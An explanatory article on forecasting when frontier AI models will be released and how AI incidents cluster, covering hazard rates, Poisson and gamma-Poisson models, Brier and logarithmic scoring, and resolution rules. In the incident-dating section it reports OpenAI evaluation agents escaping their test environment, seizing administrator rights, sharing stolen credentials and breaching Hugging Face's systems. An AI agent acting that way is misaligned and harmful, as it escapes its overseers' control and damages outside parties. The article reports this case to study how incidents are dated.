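# Forecasting when frontier AI models will be released and when AI safety incidents will cluster

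## What is being predicted, and how is such a prediction stated and scored?

Forecasting frontier AI events means assigning probabilities to the date on which a developer will release its next leading model and to the number of serious AI incidents in a given period. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. Both kinds of forecast draw on the statistics of waiting times and counts, which actuaries and epidemiologists also use for deaths and outbreaks. AI forecasters have much less to work with, because past events are few, the rates keep changing, and the date of an event can depend on which definition is used.

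Several groups, including outside testers and security teams, make decisions that depend on such dates and counts. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the upcoming model Astra. Astra launched 27 days later, and testers with a good estimate of that date would have known how much work they could do before it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its limits on the model would also hold back agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities, so their security teams need some idea of when they will get the full tool.

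Regulators need such forecasts mostly to plan their workload. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death and 15 days otherwise. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An office that receives these reports has to staff for its busiest weeks, which an annual average does not show. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at government safety institutes, companies, universities and civil-society groups, who consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or more severe. Those are trends up to now, and planning around them requires some guess at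 how they will continue.

### The dates of a release

A single release can have several possible dates, as GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI had publicly named the model by 7 August 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had given no earlier model, and wrote that it planned to make Astra available "soon". OpenAI launched the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) from that day begins "Today, we are releasing GPT‑6 Astra", but its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for the same date state that access is going to a limited set of organisations and that the model is "not yet generally available".

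The first users of GPT-6 Astra came from Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Business customers and Pro subscribers ($100 or $200 a month) had the model a day later, and Plus subscribers ($20 a month) had it a few hours after that, according to updates on 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* page.

Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that even then, Plus subscribers could use Astra only in the parts of ChatGPT meant for longer jobs and for programming, while the ordinary chat window required a more expensive plan. OpenAI compensated paying customers for each day they had to wait, counting from 3 September. On 7 October it began rolling out "GPT-6" in the ordinary chat window, with free users to follow a day later. These users got two sibling models, Sol and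 Luna, while Astra itself still required the Pro option.

"When will OpenAI release GPT-6?" has at least three defensible answers: 3 September, 4 September and 7 October. A forecaster therefore needs a resolution rule, which states in writing how the correct answer will be decided. Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?* includes one for an earlier release. The question comes from a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. The rule required the model to be open to the general public. An open beta or an open waiting list counted, but a closed beta or any private access did not. Specialised and cheaper variants were also excluded.

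Applied to Astra, the rule would exclude 3 September. It would probably accept 4 September, though a trader with money on a later date could argue that paid access in some parts of one product is not access for the general public. The market had a separate contract for each day from 8 to 30 December and another for 31 December or later, so a shift of one day would move the whole payout to another contract.

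### The dates of an incident

Incidents are harder to date than releases, because the people who know about them often find out late and take more time to publish. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with software tools) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI dates the start of the activity to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, so even the event date is a range.

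One could also date the start of the incident earlier. Agents in other training runs had reached the internet through the same internal package server by 26 May, and on 26 June agents took administrator rights on it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI treats all of this as activity before the incident. Another analyst might count one long incident starting in May, or three separate ones. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has yet to settle when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many.

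The two companies discovered the attack at different times. Hugging Face knew of it by 16 July, when it disclosed the attack, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI connected the alert to the attack, and on 21 July it told the public. The attack and the attacker's identity therefore have different disclosure dates. As of 24 July, neither company had published the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

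The last date is when the case entered a database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms and near harms, lists the case as number 1604 with an incident date of 11 July. An editor inferred that date from Hugging Face's statement that the intruders had moved through its systems over the weekend before the disclosure, and OpenAI's later account supports the inference. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added numbers 1471 to 1618 between the start of May and the end of July, so it added 1604 sometime in the two weeks or so after 16 July.

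The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor based on news stories, which has at least three entries for the Hugging Face break-in: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July; *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July; and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated 26 July. The last entry's summary, labelled "AI generated", dates the break-in to 22 July, more than a week too late. Counting these entries would give three incidents within six days instead of one.

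A question about incidents therefore has to specify more than a deadline. Mengesha and colleagues propose the template "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is whoever or whatever is at risk, O is what exposes them, R is the harm to count and T is the period. An example could be "Among companies that host AI models, how many suffer a break-in by another firm's AI agents per quarter?" The forecaster still has to specify which of an incident's dates determines its quarter and whose record settles the count.

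### A forecast as a distribution over dates

A single predicted date leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A fuller forecast spreads 100% of probability over all the dates on which the event could fall, with some left over for "later than any of these". Suppose someone expects a release soon and works in weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of release in that week | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
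| Cumulative probability at the week's end | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | – |
| Survival function at the week's end | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% | – |
| Hazard during the week | 10% | 22% | 43% | 50% | – |

The cumulative probability, F(t), is the chance that the event has happened by time t. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the chance that it has not. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given period if it has not happened earlier. For week 3, it is the 30% probability assigned to that week divided by the 70% chance of reaching week 3 without a release.

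The first and last rows are easy to confuse. As of today, a release is less likely in week 4 than in week 3. But if week 3 ends with no release, the probability of a release in week 4 rises to about 50%.

The same division updates the forecast as time passes. After two weeks without a release, 70% of the original probability remains, so the forecaster divides each remaining probability by 0.7. The probability of a release in week 3 rises from 30% to 43%, and the probability of "later" rises from 20% to 29%. A release next week and a long delay both become more likely because weeks 1 and 2 have been ruled out.

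The simplest possible assumption is that the hazard never changes. If the mean waiting time is m days, the chance of a release on any one day is about 1/m, and the chance of getting through t days without one is about (1 − 1/m) multiplied by itself t times. Unless m is very small, this comes close to exp(−t/m), where exp is the exponential function. Hence

P(event within t) = 1 − exp(−t/m).

With a mean wait of 60 days, the chance of a release is 39% within 30 days, 63% within 60 days and 78% within 90. The chance reaches 50% at about day 42, well before the mean, because a few very long waits raise the mean.

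If the hazard is constant, the chance of a release in the next 30 days does not depend on how long the wait has already been. After 60 days without a release, it is still 39%, the same as at the start. This is hard to believe of AI models, because the hazard for Astra was surely far higher on 2 September, the day after OpenAI had written "soon", than it had been in June. The formula is best seen as a starting point for someone who knows only the average wait.

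### Counts and clusters

With incidents the usual question is how many rather than when. If incidents arrive independently of each other at a given average rate, statisticians speak of a Poisson process, and the number in any period follows the Poisson distribution. Where λ is the average number per period, the chance of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = λ^k × exp(−λ) / k!

Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. If serious incidents average two a month (λ = 2), the chance of having none in a given month is 14%. The chance is 27% for one, 27% for two, 18% for three, 9% for four and about 5% for five or more. The chance of none is exp(−λ), which is also the survival function under a constant hazard, because the formulas for counts and waiting times express the same assumption.

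A cluster can be defined as more incidents within a stated period than a stated baseline rate would make likely. If the baseline is two incidents a month, five in one month could reasonably count as a cluster. If the baseline is four, five or more incidents would occur in 37% of months by chance, so such a month needs no explanation.

The length of the forecast period matters as much. With a baseline of two incidents a month, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the next twelve months will have five or more, even if the underlying danger doesn't change. A forecast that gives even odds of such a month within the year therefore adds almost nothing to the baseline.

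Of the Poisson formula's assumptions, independence is the most likely to fail. OpenAI found that in the Hugging Face case, agents in separate evaluations reproduced an attack technique that another agent had used first and passed stolen credentials to each other over an improvised message board. If an analyst counted each of those intrusions as an incident, the formula would greatly underestimate the probability of such a run.

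### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of twenty events a 70% chance is calibrated at that level if fourteen of them happen, and overconfident if only ten do.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose three of ten possible releases happen. A forecaster who gave every release a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't indicate which three to expect. A second forecaster, who gave 90% to the three that happened and 10% to the seven that didn't, is slightly underconfident but far more useful.

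The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In the ten-release example, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.01.

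The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not.

Under both scores, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Suppose two people gave a serious incident chances of 1% and 0.1%, and it then happened. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, 0.98 and 0.998, because that score can't exceed 1. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero would have scored infinity. The logarithmic score seems the better guide for rare and harmful events, although one rash forecast can outweigh a long record of good ones.

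For forecasts over dates, the logarithmic score ignores how close the wrong guesses were to the actual date. Suppose the release in the table comes in week 3. The score is −ln(0.30) = 1.20, even if the forecaster put the other 70% on week 1, which seems unfair to someone who spread it over the neighbouring weeks. One remedy is the ranked probability score, which applies the Brier idea to the cumulative probabilities and adds up the squared gaps. The true cumulative values for weeks 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the forecast in the table scores 0.30 and the forecast with 70% on week 1 scores 0.98.

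### Scoring before the event has happened

Many questions about AI stay open for months, and scoring only those that have closed favors forecasters who always expect events to happen soon. If ten models are each given an 80% chance of release within 30 days and four are released in that time, the Brier score over those four is an excellent 0.04. Over all ten it is 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

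The remedy is to treat each week as a yes-or-no forecast and count the absence of an event as an outcome, so that scoring can begin before the event occurs. If two weeks pass without a release, the forecaster in the table, who gave this a 70% chance, has a logarithmic score so far of −ln(0.70) = 0.36. A rival who gave it a 40% chance has a score of 0.92. If the release then comes in week 3, the first forecaster adds −ln(0.43) = 0.85 for that week's hazard, for a total of 1.20, the same as if the forecast had been scored once at the end.

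This works well for releases, because everyone can see whether a model is out. But an incident may have happened without being public yet. On 14 July, a scorer would have marked the question "Will an AI agent from a leading developer break into another company's production systems by 13 July 2026?" as "no". Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unknown agents on 16 July, and their developer was not publicly known until OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. If the deadline had been 12 July, the scorer would have had to wait even longer, because the dates of the attack were still not public on 24 July. A careful rule for incident questions therefore uses the event date but leaves the result open for some weeks or months after the deadline. A rule that uses the disclosure date lets the question close at once, but the forecast is then partly about how quickly companies publish.

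## How much does a developer's past release rhythm say about its next release?

The simplest release forecast uses only the dates of the developer's earlier releases. OpenAI is a convenient example, because it launched eight leading models in thirteen months:

| Model | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
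| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain the dates for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the same dates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 as the table does. OpenAI's entry for GPT-5 has no date and describes the model as "slowly rolling out", so the table uses the launch announcement's date.

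The seven gaps average 56 days, with a standard deviation of about 25 days. Assuming a constant hazard and the same mean, the chance of another flagship within 30 days of a launch is 1 − exp(−30/56), or 41%.

This is probably too high. If the hazard were constant, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about as large as their mean, because very short and very long waits would both be common. The standard deviation of OpenAI's gaps is less than half their mean.

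### A hazard that rises with time

The gamma distribution can describe waits that are more regular than a constant hazard would produce. It has a mean and a "shape". A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard, and larger shapes give more regular waits. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives a quick estimate of the shape, which for OpenAI is (56/24.8)², or about 5.

A shape of 5 has a simple interpretation. Suppose a release requires five stages, one after another, each with a constant hazard and an average length of 56/5 = 11.2 days. The total wait then follows a gamma distribution with shape 5 and a mean of 56 days, and

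P(release within t days) = 1 − exp(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24), where x = t/11.2.

The terms in the bracket, each multiplied by exp(−x), are the Poisson probabilities that exactly zero to four stages, respectively, are finished by day t. When t is 30, x is 2.68 and the chance of a release is 13%, less than a third of the first estimate.

The hazard rises because all five stages lie ahead on the day after a launch, while after two months only one or two are likely to remain. Compared with the constant hazard, the gamma model therefore makes a new release less likely just after a launch and more likely later on:

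| Days since the last release | Hazard per day, constant | Hazard per day, gamma | Release in the next 30 days, constant | Release in the next 30 days, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0% | 41% | 13% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 41% | 56% |
| 56 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 41% | 73% |
| 90 | 1.8% | 5.1% | 41% | 81% |

Training, testing and preparing a launch all take time, which is a reason to expect few releases soon after the previous one, even if OpenAI's work doesn't really divide into five stages. However, a company can develop several models in parallel, and OpenAI twice released one flagship model about four weeks after another.

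### What seven gaps can establish

The seven gaps are about 37 times as probable under the gamma model as under the constant hazard. This ratio overstates the gamma model's advantage because the model's shape was fitted to the same seven gaps, but a constant hazard still looks wrong.

The size of the correction is much less certain. A 95% likelihood interval for the shape is roughly 2 to 14. If the mean stays at 56 days, the chance of a release in the first 30 days is 29% with a shape of 2 and 2% with a shape of 14. The mean is also uncertain, with a conventional 95% interval of 33 to 79 days.

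A forecaster could also ignore both models and count past gaps. Two of the seven gaps (29%) were shorter than 30 days. The expected number is about one under the gamma model and about three under the constant hazard, so two would not be surprising under either. The probability of a release in the first 30 days is probably between 2% and 30%, and even this range assumes that the rhythm is not changing.

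### The test in autumn 2026

OpenAI's next flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it came out on 17 November simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, Codex (OpenAI's programming tool) and the developer API. That leaves little room for the kind of dispute over release dates that GPT-6 Astra caused.

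The gap was 75 days, from 3 September to 17 November. On the question of whether a new flagship would be released within 30 days of 3 September, the constant hazard has a Brier score of 0.17 and the gamma model 0.02. The gamma model assigned 17 November a probability of 0.92%, compared with 0.47% under the constant hazard. This one release therefore shifts the odds toward the gamma model by a factor of about two, which is modest support.

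A cruder test, which covers more releases, is to forecast each gap from the third onwards as the average of all earlier gaps. The six forecasts up to November would have missed by about 15 days on average and 33 days at worst. Using only the previous gap as the forecast would have been worse, with an average miss of 24 days. The long-run average therefore seems to help somewhat, though a two-week error is large for an eight-week wait.

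From 17 November, the constant-hazard model gives a 54% chance of another flagship by 31 December, and the gamma model gives 36%. As of about 26 November, the table of OpenAI models on endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long companies support their software, listed no later flagship. If the year ends without one, the Brier score will be 0.30 for the constant-hazard model and 0.13 for the gamma model.

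### What counts as a flagship

All of these results depend on leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on 29 September, 26 days after GPT-6 Astra. If it counts as a new flagship, then one was released within 30 days, and the Brier scores become 0.34 for the constant hazard and 0.75 for the gamma model. The gamma model would then score worse than the constant hazard instead of better.

If "flagship" means the most capable model on offer, GPT-6.1 Sol does not seem to count as one. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), which compares the companies' current models, classes Astra as the higher-capability tier and GPT-6.1 Sol as a newer, cheaper general model. The argument for counting GPT-6.1 Sol is that it had a higher version number than Astra and that OpenAI advertised "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's standard prices.

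A model's name is not a reliable guide to its place in a developer's lineup. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, it called Sol "our flagship model", according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. Two months later Astra took the top place, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the new Sol as one of its "faster, more affordable models". A forecasting question written in July about "the next Sol" would have resolved on 22 September with a model that was not the flagship.

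Codex models, which specialise in programming, raise the same problem in the historical record. The list of eight flagships includes GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI presented as its most capable coding model and also as a step towards a general-purpose agent. It leaves out GPT-5-Codex (15 September 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025). Other choices produce quite different forecasts for the 30 days after a release:

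| Models counted, August 2025 to September 2026 | Gaps | Mean | Standard deviation | Constant hazard | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight flagships | 7 | 56 days | 25 days | 41% | 13% |
| Without GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 65 days | 25 days | 37% | 5% |
| With all three Codex models | 9 | 44 days | 22 days | 50% | 30% |

The gamma column uses the nearest whole-number shape for each row (5, 7 and 4). Its values vary by a factor of six, even though the first and last dates are the same in every row.

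Counting previews as releases has less effect on the average. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 a limited release about two months after GPT-5.5, and Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are here* (2026) places that preview in June. Using a date in late June instead of 9 July shortens one gap and lengthens the next by the same number of days, so the mean stays at 56 days and the standard deviation barely changes. But a bet on a release by 30 June would win only if the preview counted.

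At the other extreme, a forecaster could count every new language model. After Astra, OpenAI's developer *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, GPT-6 Rosalind for the life sciences on 30 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. With GPT-6.2, that makes six release days in 75 days, or one every 12.5 days.

Any of these rules can be reasonable, but the forecaster has to apply the same one to the release history and to the question. Counting GPT-6.1 Sol as the next release would mean adding cheaper models to the history, such as GPT-5.4 mini, released on 18 March 2026. That would have shortened the average gap between releases and raised the probability of an early release under both forecasting models.

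### Other developers' rhythms

Anthropic seems to release its main models more regularly than OpenAI does. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. The first four gaps are about three months each, and the last is about two.

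Adding two or three months to April 2026 gives June or July. Anthropic did launch Claude Fable 5 in June, although *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that users had to wait until 1 July for access to be restored. This is a small success for the method, but *Think Fast* lists only the models it tested, so the regularity may partly result from that selection. The dates are also given only by month, so two releases "three months apart" could be about 60 to 120 days apart.

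Google's release rhythm differs between its model lines. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the more capable line, appeared on 19 February 2026. More than seven months later it was still the current Pro model and officially a preview, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*. Over the same period, the faster and cheaper Flash line went from Gemini 3.5 on 19 May to 3.8 on 2 September. An average over both lines would not describe either one accurately, and a rule that excludes previews would leave Gemini 3.1 Pro without a release date.

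OpenAI's releases also used to be much further apart. *Think Fast* dates GPT-3 to May 2020, GPT-3.5 to March 2022 and GPT-4 to March 2023, leaving gaps of 22 and 12 months. A forecaster who included these gaps would have calculated a much longer average wait and been badly wrong about 2026.

### Do rivals' releases bunch together?

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. When several developers release frequently, their release dates often coincide by chance, so the shared date is weak evidence that one company was responding to the other.

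If five developers each launch a leading model every 56 days on average, independently and on random working days, any two of them will share a launch day about 0.17 times a year. Five developers make ten pairs, so the expected number of shared days is 1.7 a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 82%.

Developers favour certain weekdays, which makes shared release days even more likely. OpenAI released seven of its eight flagships on a Thursday and the other, GPT-5.1, on a Wednesday, so most of the gaps in the first table are multiples of seven days. The shared launch day of 5 February was also a Thursday. If all five developers released only on Thursdays, chance alone would produce about eight shared days a year. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out on a Tuesday, so the pattern does not always hold.

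A rough test is possible with dates from the spring and summer of 2026. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* and the other release tables cover nine launches between 23 April and 3 September:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| 24 April | DeepSeek V4 Preview (DeepSeek) |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
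| 16 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) and Grok 4.5 (xAI) |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |

Three pairs of launches by different developers were at most one day apart. If the nine dates had fallen at random on weekdays in this period, the expected number of such pairs would be about 0.9, and the chance of three or more would be roughly 6%.

That is weak evidence of bunching, and it is weaker than it looks. The period begins and ends with a close pair, which raises the count, and a shared preference for certain weekdays would raise it further. The list is also incomplete, and adding more launches would increase the number of close pairs expected by chance.

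In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied how bond yields moved in the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Many of these windows overlapped. But releases averaged about one every three weeks, and at that rate about 86% of neighbouring windows would overlap even if release dates were random, so the overlap is not evidence for or against coordination.

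There is some evidence that companies time releases around their own events. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay, its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Conference dates are useful to forecasters because they are public well in advance.

Release dates alone are not enough to tell whether companies time their launches against rivals. Two companies might launch on the same day because one wanted to overshadow the other, because both avoid Mondays and Fridays, or by coincidence. Better evidence would be internal messages, or a case where a company moved a scheduled launch when a rival announced its own. The release tables contain neither. Until someone finds such evidence, a rival's launch should probably raise the estimated hazard only a little.

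### Counting models above a compute threshold

Another method forecasts how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute, without predicting which companies will release them or when. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US government adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025.

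Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the total supply of compute for AI and work down to the number of models it can pay for:

1. They assume that the total grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the past growth in training compute, and 3.4, from another analyst's forecast, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
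2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Serving users, experiments and other work take the rest.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total, so roughly 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.
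4. They draw models at random within each size band until the band's compute runs out, and then count the models above each threshold.

In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models between a tenth of that size and the full size received 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If they had averaged 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP each, that would have been enough to train about ten models, compared with the actual number of 11.

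The result is sensitive to how much of a year's training compute goes into the single largest model. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train a model of that size, and if it is 5%, at most twenty can. Kumar and Manning vary the share between these limits and run the calculation 1,000 times to get a range.

They tested the method by retrodiction, which means "forecasting" years whose results are already known. The table shows the actual cumulative number of models, followed by the method's median and its 90% interval:

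| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2; 1 (0–4) | 9; 13 (8–27) | 29; 29 (19–60) | 54; 54 (36–128) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0; 0 (0–0) | 3; 2 (0–3) | 8; 8 (3–10) | 19; 22 (13–44) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 4; 4 (0–5) |

All twelve results fall within the intervals, as do all twelve from a second test, which counted each year's models within a certain distance of the largest one. The medians were less accurate in the second test. There were 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2021 and 16 in 2022, but the median was 9 for both years.

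Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence that the intervals will hold in future, which seems too generous. They based the method's main assumptions on data from 2017 to 2023, so the data they used to build it included the test years. Four of the twelve results in the table are zeros that the method could hardly have missed. The closest thing to an independent check is 2024, where the method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and the research organisation Epoch AI had counted 24. But Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

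Their forecast, again cumulative and with 90% intervals, rises steeply:

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The medians for the 10^26 FLOP threshold imply about 17 new models during 2026, or one every three weeks across the whole industry. A regulator could plan its workload around that rate without knowing which company will be next. If the threshold is instead set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest existing model, the workload stays nearly flat, at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

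The intervals cover uncertainty about growth and about how developers divide their compute, but not missing data. Kumar and Manning relied on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller and less prominent ones, so they think their medians are more likely too low than too high. For some assumptions they had only six yearly values, fewer than the seven gaps between OpenAI's flagships.

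## How can a rate be estimated from a handful of events when it keeps changing?

OpenAI's average of 56 days between flagships comes from only seven gaps, and a single developer may have even fewer serious incidents on record. A rate estimated from so few events could be far from the true one, and a forecaster who treats it as exact will be overconfident. The gamma-Poisson model accounts for this uncertainty by using a distribution over possible rates instead of a single rate.

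### From two incidents to a forecast

The gamma distribution described the waits between OpenAI's releases. Here it describes uncertainty about the rate itself, and the calculation has three steps:

1. The forecaster chooses a prior, which is a distribution for the monthly rate λ before seeing the record. In Gamma(a, b), the probability of each rate is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ), and the mean is a/b. This prior has the same effect as having already seen a incidents in b months.
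2. The record shows n incidents in T months. If incidents follow a Poisson process, the chance of such a record is proportional to λ^n × exp(−Tλ). Multiplying this by the prior gives another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + n, b + T), so the whole update consists of two additions.
3. To forecast the next t months, the forecaster averages the Poisson probabilities over all possible rates, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The result is the negative binomial distribution.

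Writing A for a + n and B for b + T, the negative binomial probabilities are

P(0) = (B/(B + t))^A

P(k + 1) = P(k) × (A + k)/(k + 1) × t/(B + t)

Suppose a hypothetical developer had two serious incidents in the last 12 months. The prior for the incident rate is Gamma(0.5, 0), a common default equivalent to having seen half an incident in zero months. Updating on the two incidents gives Gamma(2.5, 12), with a mean of 2.5 incidents a year. The chance of no serious incidents in the next three months is then (12/15)^2.5, or 57%.

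| Next three months | Uncertain rate | Rate known to be 2 a year | Rate known to be 2.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one incident | 43% | 39% | 46% |
| Three or more incidents | 4.1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

A forecaster who treats the rate of two incidents a year as known would give a quarter with three incidents a one-in-70 chance. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate raises that chance to about one in 24.

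Part of this difference comes from the prior's extra half incident, which raises the average rate from 2 to 2.5 incidents a year. The last column removes that effect. Compared with a known rate of 2.5, uncertainty about the rate makes a quarter with no incidents slightly more likely and a cluster more likely too. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.4 to 6.4. At 6.4 incidents a year, 22% of quarters would have three or more, while at 0.4 almost none would.

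The effect grows with the length of the forecast. The variance of the negative binomial is its mean times (1 + t/B), so it exceeds the mean by 25% over three months and by 100% over a year. The chance of six or more incidents in the next year is 10%, compared with 1.7% if the rate were known to be two a year. Overdispersed yearly counts aren't enough to conclude that incidents trigger each other, because developers with different constant rates would produce the same pattern.

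With two incidents, the forecast still depends on the prior. A Gamma(0, 0) prior would give a 36% chance of at least one incident in three months, and a Gamma(1, 0) prior would give 49%. A forecaster should probably publish the prior along with the forecast.

### Events that have never happened

Forecasters also get questions about incidents with no precedent. The recorded rate for these is zero, but few people would accept a forecast of zero.

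The traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in S of T trials, the rule estimates the chance that it happens in the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2), which is the observed frequency after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* describes how Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. The calculation ignores everything people know about why the sun rises.

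The rule has another problem when the data cover a stretch of time, because someone has to decide what a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another decade without one is 2/3. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. Cutting the decade into ever smaller pieces brings the answer down to 50%, and they use this limit as the basis for a version in continuous time:

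P(no event in the next t) = (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

Here T is the length of the record in any unit. The gamma-Poisson method gives the same forecast with a Gamma(1, 0) prior, so the two methods differ only in the size of the imaginary count.

The formula removes the arbitrary unit of time, but someone still has to choose when the record starts. Suppose that by the start of December 2026 no AI agent had ever shut down a power grid, and a forecaster wants the chance that one will do so within six months. The clock could start with any of several models:

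| Clock starts with | Months without an event | Gamma(1, 0) prior | Gamma(0.5, 0) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 45 | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 16 | 27% | 15% |
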